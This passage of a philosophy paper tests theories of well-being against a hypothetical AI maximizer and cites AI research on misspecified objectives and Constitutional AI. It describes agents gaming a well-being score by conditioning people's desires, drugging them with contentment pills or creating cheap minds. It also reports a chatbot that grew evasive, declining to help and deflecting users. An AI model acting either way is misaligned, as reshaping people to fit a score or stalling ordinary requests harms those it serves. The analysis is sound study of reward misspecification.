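The natural reply is that meeting a need only prevents harm. Fardell reports that most contemporary accounts, including Wiggins's, link needs to a minimum that others owe us, and that they typically treat going without as a harm. If a met need counts as zero and an unmet need as less, as on Fehige's view of desires, nobody can do better than zero, so the agent gains nothing by making thirsty creatures. But a world without needy beings is then sure to score zero, the best possible result.

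An inhabited world would tie with the empty one only if no need in it ever went unmet. Suppose eight billion people have ten needs each, and the agent can reduce the chance that any given need goes unmet in a year to one in a million. It should still expect 80,000 unmet needs a year, compared with none in the empty world. An agent that maximizes its expected score therefore prefers the empty world to any inhabited world where a need might go unmet. Staying alive may itself be a need, in which case killing everyone would leave needs unmet, but the agent still has a reason to arrange for nobody else to be born.

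Counting only a minimum also leaves out a lot. Fardell's example is an edifying but unexciting book, which might do you good although you neither want nor need it.

Fardell avoids the empty world by rejecting the idea that needs are always minimal or that meeting them only prevents harm. Fardell (2020) had already argued, against Amartya Sen, that the valuable ends of people's lives can themselves be needs. The later theory concerns *personal* needs, which are the things a person's commitments require of her. Painting is a commitment for someone who cannot give it up or replace it with anything else, but not for someone who paints because she enjoys it and could happily take up something else. Relationships, causes, vocations and traditions can also be commitments. Meeting personal needs is a major part of living well.

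Fardell also denies that a person raises her well-being by acquiring a new commitment and meeting it. An agent would therefore have no reason to make you passionately committed to the pebble in your pocket. This is because no common quantity underlies the commitments. Each has its own requirements, and "well-being" is only a name for meeting them and for whatever other good things a person has.

If this is right, it also rules out full substitution. Pure pleasure is good on Fardell's theory, but no amount of it takes priority over a commitment, and one commitment can't stand in for another. The opposing view, which Fardell calls *structural monism*, is that we can represent everything good for a person as amounts of one currency. It depends on Independence, the assumption that how much one consideration counts relative to another does not change when others come into play. Fardell thinks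 Independence fails for commitments. Suppose a young woman feels bound to become a doctor and also to become a scientist. If we give each career a score, she should choose the one with the higher score. But perhaps her commitments are really to helping the sick and to scientific inquiry, and she can honour both as an immunologist. How strong a reason she has to choose a career depends on how it fits with the rest.

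This is the best defence against full substitution that any of the candidates offers, but it protects the commitments themselves less well. Suppose Marta is committed to her sister and to painting, and arthritis has stopped her from painting. An agent could cure her hands or remove her commitment to painting. Fardell says that having more or fewer commitments is not in itself better or worse. If that means that having two commitments and meeting both is exactly as good as having one and meeting it, then removing the commitment does Marta as much good as curing her hands, and it may well take fewer resources.

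Fardell could reply that "neither better nor worse" does not imply "equally good", since there is no scale to place the two lives on. But then the theory does not rank the two outcomes, and a maximizer may choose either. A better reply is that Marta's commitment still binds her when the agent chooses. If she gives up painting, she fails to do something she needs to do, and nothing she gets in return cancels the loss. This reply again depends on judging the change by the person as she is before it. It would not apply to new people, whom the agent could make without any commitments. Fardell allows that some people may already have no commitments.

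Critics of giving commitments absolute priority point out that people accept tiny risks of death for trivial pleasures, and that this seems reasonable. Fardell takes the objection seriously and hopes to answer it by showing that, when such risks are justified, people run them for the sake of other needs. The objection is more pressing for a powerful agent, because it can almost always do a little more to make Marta's commitments slightly more secure. If no amount of pleasure outweighs any increase in security, the agent will almost never act to give her pleasure.

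Fardell might fairly say that the theory was never meant to do any of this. It describes how things look to a person deciding how to live, and Fardell warns against simply applying it to other settings, such as public policy.

### What merits desire

Henry Sidgwick distinguished being desirable from being desired. He thought that my ultimate good is what I would desire if my desires were in harmony with reason. A maximizer that changes our desires does not thereby change what is desirable, so a theorist who says that her listed goods are good because they merit desire seems to have a defence against it.

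Reichlin's theory is of this kind. He takes desirability to be what the goods on the list have in common, and he thinks that something is desirable if and only if it meets five conditions:

- Most people desire it most of the time.
- Most people who have it welcome and enjoy it, even if they did not want it before.
- The satisfaction it brings lasts.
- People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
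- People miss it deeply when they lose it.

Six goods meet the conditions: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. Health qualifies because of the last condition, since we hardly notice it until we fall ill. Revenge fails because its satisfaction soon fades, and Reichlin suspects that pleasure fails for the same reason.

A maximizer would design a product to meet all five conditions. Parfit's addictive drug would fail because it gives no pleasure, but the maximizer could develop a harmless monthly pill that produces a calm contentment for as long as people keep taking it. Most people want the pill, and those who try it without much interest are glad they did. Some take the contentment for granted until a friend reminds them how anxious they used to be, and anyone who runs out is miserable. The pill meets all five conditions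 and costs almost nothing.

Reichlin might accept the pill as a good. He says that the list is open and new circumstances may suggest an addition when experience shows that something meets the conditions. Friendship and knowledge would still be on the list, and some relief from anxiety would do most of us good. But he also says that the theory involves no hierarchy among the goods, so it allows an agent to supply vast quantities of the pill and very little of anything else.

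The agent could also exploit the phrase "most people". If about eight billion people are alive and the agent creates nine billion more who deeply and lastingly love gravel, then most people love gravel. By the five conditions, gravel would then be good for the original eight billion too, which can't be right.

Reichlin answers, rightly I think, that people's desires reveal that something is good but do not make it good, and that this evidence is defeasible. Once an agent has tampered with people's desires, they are no longer much evidence of anything, just as a thermometer no longer shows the temperature of a room when someone holds a match under it. But this means that meeting the five conditions is not sufficient for being desirable. Something else must be, and Reichlin says that desirability rests on basic features of human nature. The agent can then ask whether he means our present nature,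 which brings back the problem of the gravel sorters.

He also considers dropping the list and applying the conditions directly to each situation, but rejects this because it would invite mistaken judgements. Keeping the list is a sensible precaution against human error, and it would be a better one against an agent that can produce situations designed to meet the conditions.

A fittingness theorist goes further by relying on what is really valuable rather than on what people reliably enjoy. Rossi and Tappolet (2022), in *Well-Being as Fitting Happiness*, hold that happiness is a broadly positive balance of emotions, moods and sensory pleasures, which they think of as perceptions of value. Fear presents a dog as fearsome, so it is fitting if there is a dog and it is fearsome, and unfitting if the dog is a hologram or a harmless puppy. Happiness is fitting to the extent that its objects have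 the value the person feels they have. On their view, well-being consists in fitting happiness, and a person has more of it the more intense her feelings are and the more they reflect what she herself values.

This blocks the crudest exploits. Someone who delights in counting blades of grass gains little or nothing, because the activity doesn't merit delight. The agent also can't gain without limit by making a feeling more intense. Rossi and Tappolet say that a feeling is only partly fitting if it presents its object as more valuable than it is, so ecstasy over a cup of coffee adds little.

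Instead, the agent will look for something that really deserves strong feeling and takes the fewest resources to provide. Good music is a plausible choice, because recordings are easy to copy. The agent then conditions people to love music above everything else and plays it to them all day. Rossi and Tappolet accept that someone who loves music because of perverse conditioning benefits from her happiness. They are comfortable with this because acquiring values improperly will probably take an emotional toll at some point, and because brainwashing is wrong even if it doesn't make the victim worse off. Neither reason would restrain an agent whose only objective is well-being, since it can learn to condition people without the emotional toll and gives no weight to wrongness that doesn't reduce well-being.

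The listeners don't have to do anything, either. Rossi and Tappolet allow that a person can get well-being from happiness without exercising any agency, partly because they want people with severely impaired agency to count as able to live well. That is a decent reason, and it would be a mistake to give it up just to stop the maximizer.

They also make a concession in a footnote, to answer the worry that pleasant feelings are surely good for us even when unfitting. In some pleasures, the person also enjoys the pleasant state itself, and this second layer of enjoyment is fitting if the state really is enjoyable. So life in Nozick's experience machine contains some well-being, though less than the same experiences would outside. The difference may be too small to matter to an agent that considers how many resources each option uses. If an hour in the machine is worth a tenth of an hour outside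 and uses a thousandth of the resources, the agent gets a hundred times as much well-being from the same resources by building machines.

Someone might therefore say only that the goods on the list merit desire, without specifying what that involves. *Fittingness and Well-Being* describes an old idea, recently revived, that fittingness is the most fundamental normative concept. On that view, fittingness explains goodness, reasons and what we ought to do, and no more basic normative concept explains it. This leaves an agent with nothing to exploit, but also without guidance. To act at all, it needs a measurable stand-in for what merits desire, such as what people say on reflection, and it can influence what people say. Reichlin's conditions are one such stand-in, and they don't rule out the pill.

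### Enjoying what is worthwhile

Parfit discussed the possibility that neither pleasure nor knowledge is any good for us on its own, and that what benefits a person is enjoying, or being engaged by, something worthwhile. *Well-being as enjoying the good* (Kagan 2009) develops a theory of this kind. Requiring both enjoyment or engagement and a worthwhile object blocks exploits that either requirement would allow alone. Euphoric reward circuits don't qualify because they enjoy nothing worthwhile, and a vast library that nobody cares about benefits no one, even though it is worthwhile.

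The combination that uses the fewest resources is the smallest mind that can enjoy the least demanding worthwhile thing. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines, and knowing it is surely worth something. So the agent fills its computers with minds that understand the proof and delight in it, and has them go over it again and again.

These minds can't be as simple as the ones a hedonist's maximizer would build. On Kagan's view, the pleasure must be genuinely connected to the good, which involves believing that the thing one enjoys is good, and he argues that well-being requires at least some virtue. A mind that understands a proof, thinks it good to understand it and has a little virtue is something like a person, which is an improvement on hedonium. But the minds have no friends and no art, and they never learn any more mathematics.

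Kagan can say more, because his theory grades worth. The amount of well-being depends on how much pleasure a person takes, how valuable the good is and how fully she possesses it. Suppose we multiply the three, which is only one way to combine them. Give each mind 10 for pleasure and 1 for full possession, and let friendship be worth 100 times as much as the proof:

| What someone enjoys | Pleasure | Worth | Possession | Well-being | Cost | Well-being per unit of cost |
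|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| A long friendship | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The friend is much better off than the mind with the proof, but the agent still fills its computers with proofs. It would choose friendship only if friendship were worth more than 1,000 times as much as the proof, because friendship takes 1,000 times the resources to provide. In general, grading protects the better good only when the ratio of the two goods' worth is greater than the ratio of the resources they require. An agent can increase the resource ratio by getting better at building small minds.

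A defender could treat friendship as Mill treated the higher pleasures, and hold that no number of enjoyed proofs is as good as one enjoyed friendship. The agent would then create whichever pairs of friends need the fewest resources and still count as friends, and it would stop providing anything else, including mathematics.

She might say instead that the proof-lovers' lives are too much alike, and that the millionth adds little. This is plausible within a single life, because going over the same proof for the thousandth time probably does you less good than it did at first, but it is much less plausible across lives. Enjoying a proof is no worse for you if someone you will never meet is enjoying it too. A preference for variety among lives may be reasonable, but it isn't part of a theory of what is good for each person. The agent could also avoid the loss from repetition within a life by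 making the lives short.

The theory also lets the agent change living people. The agent can't make a worthless thing worthwhile by altering you, but it can alter which worthwhile things you enjoy. If your friends live far away and are expensive to visit, it could give you a passion for prime numbers, so that you no longer mind being just as far from your friends.

In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker rejects the combined requirement. He lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy as elements of well-being, and argues that each can benefit a person without the others. If he is right, Kagan's maximizer also leaves out some benefits. It has no reason to tell a woman how her father died if she will never take pleasure in knowing, or to give a child a harmless pleasure in something silly.

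### Where the verdicts come from

For comparison, a maximizer of satisfied desires can give people a craving for pebbles and then supply the pebbles, and it commits all four failures. In the table, "open" means that the answer depends on something the theory leaves unspecified, usually how to add things up.

| Property | Omission | Cheap production | Changing the standard | Full substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
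| Perfecting each being's nature | Yes, human goods | Yes, lamp-turners | Yes | Open |
| Perfecting human nature as it is now | Goods that a new nature would bring | Limited, if it takes a whole human life | No | Open |
| Meeting needs, with credit for each | Yes, goods nobody needs | Yes, thirsty creatures | Yes | Yes |
| Meeting needs, as avoiding harm | Yes, perhaps everyone | No | Yes, by removing needs | No, a met need scores nothing |
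| Meeting commitments (Fardell) | Perhaps pleasure | No | Open | No |
| Desirability (Reichlin) | Only if people stop missing a good | Yes, the pill | Yes, if the five conditions are sufficient | Open |
| Fitting happiness (Rossi and Tappolet) | Goods that nobody feels anything about | Yes, music and machines | Yes | Yes |
| Enjoying what is worthwhile (Kagan) | Goods that nobody enjoys | Yes, minds with a proof | Partly, what we enjoy | Yes, if we multiply |
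| Satisfied desires | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these verdicts follow from the theories themselves. Rossi and Tappolet say that a conditioned love of music can benefit someone and that there is some well-being in the experience machine. Reichlin says that his five conditions are sufficient. The preference for an empty world follows arithmetically from scoring met needs at zero. A defender who dislikes these results has to change her theory rather than question anyone's intuitions.

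Other verdicts depend on our judgement about a case. "Bare bones" perfectionism doesn't imply that a world of lamp-turners is bad, since all its inhabitants are doing perfectly. It looks like a failure because we think much of what is good is missing. Kagan could likewise say that a trillion happy lovers of Euclid would be a very good outcome, and that we find it bleak because we imagine ourselves getting bored. He would have a point, since these minds don't get bored. We are also hardly neutral judges of worlds in which something else has replaced us.

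These judgements still deserve some weight, since list theorists rely on similar ones when they draw up their lists. We can be fairly confident about Marta and the historian, because we know what it is like for someone to lose her friends or the use of her mind. Our judgements about lamp-turners are less reliable, since we have no such familiarity with their lives.

The verdicts on producing goods with few resources also depend on adding up value across lives. Kagan could keep his account of what is good for a person and deny that a new happy life makes the outcome better. His maximizer would then have no reason to create people who love Euclid, though it could still give existing people a passion for prime numbers.

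## Testing lists that have no single explanation

Most of the properties in the last section gave a maximizer something easier to produce than friendship or knowledge. Nora thinks that nothing further explains why knowledge, friendship and pleasure are good. She may feel vindicated, since her theory names no unifying property for a maximizer to pursue. Several philosophers share her view for reasons unrelated to maximizers.

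T. M. Scanlon thinks it unlikely that all good things share a good-making property. In a passage from 1993 that Woodard quotes, he describes a theory that names various goods and argues for each separately, perhaps with a different kind of reason each time. Some description might fit all the goods, for example that they answer to certain interests, but Scanlon regards this as a purely formal analysis of the word "good". Woodard compares Scanlon's view with that of intuitionists who think it a mistake to expect one informative answer to what makes our duties duties.

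In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013), Rice lists goods such as loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure, and does not look for an underlying feature that makes them all good. He sees no conceptual reason to prefer monism. According to Reichlin, Rice also thinks that anyone who demands a shared good-making property begs the question, since pluralists deny that there is one.

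### Pain without an explanation

Pain is a good example of what a theorist gains by not having to explain why things are good or bad. Fletcher, in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, points out that a list theorist can say that a toothache is bad for you simply because of how it feels. A perfectionist needs a further explanation, and the obvious one fails. If pleasure is good because it exercises our capacity to feel, then a toothache should be good too, since it exercises that capacity as much as a massage does. A maximizer who accepted this theory would cause toothaches instead of massages if toothaches were easier to cause.

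Richard Kraut suggests that a person's sensory system is disordered when she is in pain. Fletcher replies that a toothache usually comes from nerves that are working properly. Phantom limb pain, which people feel in a limb they have lost, does come from disordered nerves, but it is no worse than an ordinary pain that feels the same and lasts as long. Bradford's more sophisticated proposal is that nearly everyone aims to feel good, and someone in pain is failing to do so. Bradford calls this a "malfillment" of our capacity for practical rationality, meaning that the capacity operates but produces the wrong result.

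This gives the right verdict about toothaches, but it makes their badness depend on an aim that an agent might be able to change. If an agent gave everyone the aim of feeling bad, their toothaches would count as successes on Bradford's account. (Fletcher discusses an ascetic who already has this aim, but he does not rely on the example, since a perfectionist might accept the odd result.) If pain is bad because of how it feels, changing people's aims would not make their toothaches any less bad. The agent would have to change how toothaches feel, which would be welcome.

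### The charge of arbitrariness

List theorists who offer no single explanation face Ben Bradley's question about why their lists contain these goods and not others. The question contains two complaints, that the theorist has not told us why the items are good and that, without knowing why, nobody can decide what belongs on the list.

Fletcher answers the first complaint by saying that hedonists and desire theorists also have to stop explaining somewhere. He grants that a deeper explanation is better, other things being equal, but thinks that the desire theorists' explanation commits them to counting too many things as good. Scanlon remarks that people can have preferences about how many moons Uranus has. It is hard to believe that someone is better off if Uranus has the number she prefers.

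This is a fair reply to a hedonist who claims to have an explanation. A critic could still say that the hedonist leaves one fact unexplained while Fletcher leaves six, one for each item on his list. But that difference doesn't matter to a maximizer, because an agent that follows a correct list will do equally well whether or not anyone can explain the list. The second complaint is more serious here, because a wrong list would mislead the agent.

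Fletcher offers two tests for correcting a list. To test whether something is missing, we imagine two people who have equal amounts of everything on the list, but only one of whom has the possible addition. Suppose both have the same friendships, achievements, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, but one also appreciates music. If we think she is better off, we have some evidence that aesthetic appreciation belongs on the list. To test whether an item should be removed, we imagine two people who differ only in how much of it they have. If one has an extra friendship and we think the two are equally well off, we have some evidence that friendship doesn't belong on the list.

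This evidence can be overturned. We might think the music lover better off because music will help her make friends, in which case we have confused a means with a basic good. Or other goods on the list may already cover the apparent good. Fletcher suspects that this is true of knowledge, since whenever knowledge seems to benefit someone, she has also achieved an intellectual goal or exercised an intellectual virtue. W. D. Ross similarly left aesthetic enjoyment off his list of what is good in general because, as Heathwood reports, he thought it was a blend of pleasure and insight, which he had already counted.

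Reichlin worries that such tests rely on intuition and so won't help people who distrust it. But he also thinks critics exaggerate the disagreement. He says authors argue about religion, play and virtue, while friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on all the lists. That isn't quite right, because Fletcher's list omits knowledge. Reichlin's list also omits pleasure, which Fletcher includes. The two lists share only friendship and achievement, unless we count Fletcher's self-respect as a relative of Reichlin's autonomy.

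The differences between these lists matter little in ordinary lives, because people who have friends and achieve things usually also know a good deal and enjoy themselves. But a maximizer might separate these goods. Suppose a woman does not want to know how her father died and would exercise no virtue in finding out. An agent with Fletcher's list has reason to tell her only if doing so adds to the goods on that list. An agent with Reichlin's list has no reason to give anyone a pleasure that soon fades.

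Nobody has finished the list, either. In 2013, Fletcher did not test autonomy, aesthetic appreciation, love or freedom. Comparing two imaginary people also works best if the same things are good for everyone. Woodard thinks we should take seriously the possibility that different things are good for different people, and cites a suggestion that some things may be good for only one person. If so, a single list for everyone would leave out something good for some people.

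### Several targets instead of one

If the list is right and each good is its own good-maker, as Andrew Moore says, being a friendship is still a property, and a maximizer can look for the simplest thing that has it. By refusing a unifying property, Nora gives the maximizer several targets instead of one.

Fletcher doesn't discuss maximizers, but one could easily exploit some of the goods on his list. An achievement requires an aim, so an agent could give people aims that they can hardly fail to achieve, such as touching their noses before lunch, and count every success. The agent could change the standard in this way even though no single property unifies the list. Reichlin counts only goals with a recognizable place in human life, which include collecting stamps but not counting blades of grass. An agent that accepted his restriction could still make everyone passionate about stamps and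 then print large numbers of them to collect.

If the agent adds up the scores, it will put its resources into whichever item gives the most points per unit. Lengthening the list can't make its job harder, because the existing items still give as many points per unit as before. With all of Rice's goods on the list, such an agent would get at least as many points per unit as it would with any one of them alone.

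### The shape of the sum

Suppose that one unit of resources produces 3 points of knowledge, 2 of friendship or 5 of pleasure, and that an agent has 100 units to spend. If the score is the plain sum 3*k* + 2*f* + 5*p*, where *k*, *f* and *p* are the units spent on each good, the agent scores highest by spending all 100 on pleasure, for a total of 500. Nora believes in three basic goods and no property that unifies them, yet an agent maximizing her score acts exactly like one maximizing pleasure alone.

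Suppose that a life is only as good as its scarcest good, so its score is the smallest of 3*k*, 2*f* and 5*p*. At the best split the three are equal, since otherwise the agent could raise the smallest by moving some units from the largest. If each equals *s*, then *k* = *s*/3, *f* = *s*/2 and *p* = *s*/5, which add up to 31*s*/30. Setting this equal to 100 gives *s* = 96.8, with 32.3 units for knowledge, 48.4 for friendship and 19.4 for pleasure. Friendship gets the most because each unit produces less of it than of the other two goods.

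The table adds the square-root formula from earlier and a score that multiplies the three goods together. The last column shows what happens if the agent finds a way to make pleasure a hundred times cheaper. (In the square-root formula this turns 5√*p* into 50√*p*.)

| How the goods combine | Units for knowledge, friendship, pleasure | The same, once pleasure is 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 100 |
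| Sum of square roots | 23.7, 10.5, 65.8 | 0.4, 0.2, 99.5 |
| Product | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| Scarcest good only | 32.3, 48.4, 19.4 | 39.9, 59.9, 0.2 |

All four objectives contain the same three goods, and none contains a property that unifies them. Under the plain sum, the agent produces goods with as few resources as it can and fully substitutes one good for the others. The square roots limit the agent's shift to pleasure at first, but not once pleasure takes few enough resources to produce. Under the last rule, making pleasure easier to produce is good for friendship, because the agent needs fewer resources for pleasure and puts most of what it saves into friends.

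The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Amartya Sen's "vector view of utility", on which goods differ in quality as well as quantity. Someone who holds this view can record knowledge, friendship and pleasure as three separate numbers without adding them. Three numbers describe a life more faithfully than one, but a maximizer still has to rank the triples. The rows of the table list four ways to do this.

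Many people would choose something between the plain sum and the scarcest good. Thomas Hurka, for example, has defended the value of a well-rounded life, in which a person balances several perfections instead of pursuing only one. On this view, moderate amounts of knowledge and achievement can be better than a great deal of one and none of the other. We get the same result if we add the square roots of the amounts or multiply the amounts together. It doesn't follow that everyone should dabble, because a specialist may get much further in her one field than a dabbler does in all of hers.

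Counting only the scarcest good has problems of its own. If illness has left a man unable to be anyone's friend, though he can still enjoy the garden, his friendship score is 0 whatever the agent does. His life therefore scores 0 whether he spends the afternoon in the garden or staring at a wall, and under this rule the agent has no reason to take him outside. Multiplying the scores gives the same result. Reichlin allows that a person can flourish even if some entry on the list is almost missing from her life, which seems right, but both rules are inconsistent with this.

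The rule for combining goods also determines how many resources a mistaken entry wastes. Suppose Nora adds a fourth item that isn't really good, and a unit of resources produces only 0.1 points of it. Under the plain sum, the agent ignores the item because a unit spent on pleasure adds more points. If the score is that of the scarcest good, the four goods must again be equal, and the agent uses 90.6 of its 100 units on the false one. A false entry that is very easy to produce would instead take all the resources under the plain sum and almost none under the scarcest-good rule. A charge of arbitrariness is therefore more or less worrying depending on the combining rule, which Fletcher deliberately leaves open.

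How the goods on a list combine also affects whether we can test each one by comparing two people who differ only in that good. If a life is only as good as the good it has least of, someone who lacks knowledge gains nothing from an extra friend. We would judge two such people who differ only in that friend equally well off, and the result would count against friendship, even though it belongs on the list. The test works only if each good adds something whatever else a person has, or if we repeat it for people with many different combinations of the other goods.

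Some pluralists put facts about the whole life on their lists. Heathwood mentions variety, general improvement over time, and later success that redeems earlier tragedy. Valuing variety would discourage an agent from repeating one experience forever. Valuing improvement is riskier, because if improvement itself adds enough value to a life, an agent has a reason to arrange a miserable childhood.

### Enough knowledge to make up for agony

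Trade-offs are harder to accept when they involve pain. If you never felt any pleasure and spent two years in unrelenting agony, there would seem to be a limit to how well your life could go. But pluralists believe in some basic good other than pleasure, and it seems that enough of that good could make your life as good as you like. Lin (2024), in *Pleasure, Pain, and Pluralism about Well-Being*, defends pluralism against this objection and a more sophisticated version raised by Theron Pummer.

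We can see why the objection is tempting if we score the agony at −1,000 and let *k* units of knowledge add 3√*k*. Knowledge then outweighs the agony once *k* passes about 111,000. No human could learn that much, so the formula looks harmless in ordinary cases. But a powerful agent might be able to expand someone's mind enough for her to do so, and her life would then be good according to the formula.

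The obvious repair is to limit what each good can contribute. If knowledge can add at most 500 points, the score stays at −500 or below unless something else makes up the difference. But the same limit applies to people who are not in agony. A pluralist could instead let the limit depend on how the person feels, so that knowledge counts in full only for someone with enough pleasure in her life. If "enough" is a sharp line, a moment's extra pleasure can make an enormous difference to how good her life is, which is hard to believe. An agent would also give each person just enough pleasure to cross the line, then go back to promoting knowledge. A gradual limit avoids the jump and seems the better choice for a pluralist who wants her theory to guide such an agent.

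A list like Fletcher's has a more basic problem with agony, because it includes only what is good for people and not what is bad for them. An agent that counted only those goods would put someone through two years of agony for a one-point gain in any of them, unless the agony reduced her happiness or another listed good.

In *Radical pluralist theory of well-being*, an Edinburgh thesis, Barbieri argues that list theorists can't explain why goods and ills seem to come in pairs, such as pleasure and pain. He thinks perfectionists can explain most of the pairs, but not the goodness of pleasure or the badness of pain. An explanation would help someone who had listed the goods and forgotten the ills, because it would give her a reason to look for an ill to match each good. But she can list both without an explanation, and noticing the pattern may be enough to remind her.

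### Regret for the worse option

Some pluralists would deny that knowledge and agony can go into one sum. Heathwood's radical pluralists, who give each good its own kind of value, have two reasons to deny it. We often seem unable to compare one good with another, and gaining a better instance of one good doesn't always make up for losing a different one.

Franz Brentano thought it foolish to claim that if the pleasure of smoking a good cigar became 127 or 1,077 times as intense, it would equal the pleasure of listening to a Beethoven symphony. Heathwood points out that even a hedonist, who recognizes only one good, might therefore say that cigars and symphonies make our lives better in different ways, though both do so by being pleasant.

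Barbieri uses regret to argue for radical pluralism. Suppose you can spend a year either finishing a book or travelling with an old friend. Finishing the book would be better for you, and you choose it, but you may still regret missing the year with your friend. Barbieri argues that this regret can be rational even when only your own well-being is at stake, so that you are not just regretting your friend's disappointment. He claims that weaker forms of pluralism cannot explain such regret, because if the book gives you more of the same kind of value, it is hard to see what you have missed.

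A hedonist can say that you have missed the particular pleasures of travelling with your friend, and Heathwood makes this reply about a day at the beach. Perhaps Barbieri can show that regretting an unfamiliar pleasure is different from regretting a lost good. Even so, regret is rather indirect evidence about value. People also regret missing things because they wanted them, or because they keep imagining how they would have gone, and it is difficult to find out whether any regret would remain without these causes.

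If the argument succeeds, it still tells us little about what a maximizer would do. Barbieri's case requires one option to be worse than the other, so he needs a ranking, and he develops a version of radical pluralism on which instances of different values are comparable. An agent with that ranking chooses the book, as it would if the book simply had more points. Whether anyone ought to regret the choice afterwards makes no difference to it. (We could tell the agent to avoid causing regret, but then it might find a pill for regret.)

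A radical pluralist who denies that we can compare the goods avoids full substitution in one sense, since she never says that more pleasure makes up for a lost friendship. But because she doesn't deny it either, her maximizer could still choose only pleasure, as Nora's could when she had no formula. To protect friendship, she has to compare the goods and say that losing friendship is worse.

### Goods that the list forgot

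So far the list has contained all the goods. In *Pluralism about Well‐Being*, Lin argues that someone who cannot name any basic good can still know that there is more than one basic good or bad. If he is right, Nora can have excellent reasons to be a pluralist and still have the wrong list.

Suppose that Nora has left music off her list. She scores outcomes by 3√*k* + 2√*f* + 5√*p*, but the true value of an outcome also includes 4√*m*, where *m* is the number of units spent on music. People now spend 25 units on each of the four goods, so the true value is 14 × 5 = 70. Her agent first divides the 75 units for knowledge, friendship and pleasure more efficiently, which raises the true value to 73.4, close to the maximum of 73.5. Then it moves the 25 units for music to the other three goods. Nora's score rises from 53.4 to 61.6, but the true value falls from 73.4 to 61.6, below the original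 70.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this kind of failure in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives an agent an objective that mentions only some of them. More of any attribute is better for her, but resources are limited, so past some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. They work out the conditions under which an agent that keeps optimizing this objective will make her overall utility arbitrarily low.

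In the music example, the damage is at most 20 points, even if all the music is lost. If music contributed the logarithm of *m* instead of its square root, the loss would grow without limit as *m* approached zero. The result also depends on the goods competing for resources. If people could not enjoy anything without some music in their lives, Nora's agent would keep the music going as a means to pleasure.

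Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that results improve if the objective can refer to the whole state of the world, because the person can then tell the agent to leave unmentioned things as they are. In the example, this would have stopped the agent at 73.4. Results also improve if the person can revise the objective while the agent is working. The 2022 theorem about unhackable reward functions drops the assumption that value divides into separate attributes, but it shows only that some change of behaviour would do harm, not that the harm is large. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), found a similar rise and fall when they trained agents on imperfect objectives in simulated environments. They also gave a rule for stopping before the fall, which a designer can use if she knows how far her objective might be from the true one.

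A unifying property could help here where a bare list cannot, because Hugh's property objective would count music even if he had left it off his list. If it gives music the right score, 4√*m*, his maximizer spends 29.6 units on music and reaches the best possible value of 73.5.

The same objective counts his scrap of tissue. Suppose he has been fairly lucky and the tissue yields only 0.05 points per unit. The table compares the true value the two agents achieve as their resources grow, assuming tissue is worth nothing. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

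| Units of resources | Best possible | Nora's list, without music | Hugh's property, with the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.5 | 61.6 | 73.5 |
| 10,000 | 735 | 616 | 540 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,348 | 6,164 | 540 |

With 100 units, Hugh's agent spends nothing on tissue and does better than Nora's. With 10,000, it spends some on tissue and does worse. Hugh's agent never gets beyond 540, because it spends 5,400 units on real goods and everything after that on tissue. Nora's agent always falls short by about 16 per cent, however powerful it becomes.

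This favours the bare list for a very powerful agent, but only because the missing good is one of several whose values add up. If value is instead a product, as in Forethought's example of the five factors, a future without music is worth nothing, and Nora's agent achieves nothing of value at any scale. Hugh's risk might then be worth taking. To choose between them, we would have to know whether other goods can partly replace the forgotten one, even though we haven't thought of that good.

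## Writing the theory into an objective, with evidence from AI training

Hugh can make his property the agent's objective or borrow Nora's list. He could instead count a listed good only when it has the property, or treat the list as evidence about the property and leave the agent unsure. With any of these, he could also judge every outcome by what people are like now, or limit how hard the agent pursues its score. The table shows roughly whether each choice blocks the four failures.

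| Objective | Omission | Cheap production | Changing the standard | Full substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The property alone | Yes, if every good has the property | No | No | No |
| The list alone | No | Only of things off the list | No | Depends on the sum |
| Listed goods that have the property | No, and it loses more goods | More than the list alone | No | Depends on the sum |
| The list as evidence about the property | Partly | Partly | No | Depends on the rule for disagreements |
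| Any of these, by people's present standard | No change | No change | Mostly | No change |
| Any of these, with a limit on effort | Less severe | Less severe | Less severe | Less severe |

AI developers face a similar choice, because they also have to turn a loose idea of what is good into a score. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. None of the experiments below tests a theory of well-being. Most score chatbot answers rather than people's lives, and the systems they train are far from maximizers. Still, if a modest system already finds the gaps in a score, a powerful agent presumably would too.

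### The property alone

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared a single broad principle with a set of narrow ones. The study used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a chatbot with written principles in place of human judgements about harm. A model reads two answers to the same question and picks the one that fits a principle better. A preference model learns from many such choices to score any answer, and the chatbot trains on those scores.

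The narrow set had four principles for each of five worrying traits: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on an identity of its own. The broad principle asked only which answer was better for humanity. (It came in nine wordings, and the researchers drew one at random for each comparison.)

On questions about nine related traits, the broad principle did nearly as well as the narrow ones in some cases. On claims to an identity, it led to the harmless answer nearly 60 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing. It also worked only for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. But it helped with problems nobody had aimed at, since the preference model trained on it was better at spotting ordinary harmful answers than one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harm. Hugh's property had the same advantage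 over Nora's list when his agent kept the music that she forgot.

Problems appeared when the researchers trained chatbots on the scores. One chatbot that learned only from the broad principle was at its best after about 250 steps and then grew evasive. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it typically referred the user to human experts and offered to help with another topic. Such a reply is harmless and easy to produce, but it doesn't help the user. The researchers measured harm in two ways. On the measure that ignored evasiveness, this chatbot was the least harmful of the three they compared.

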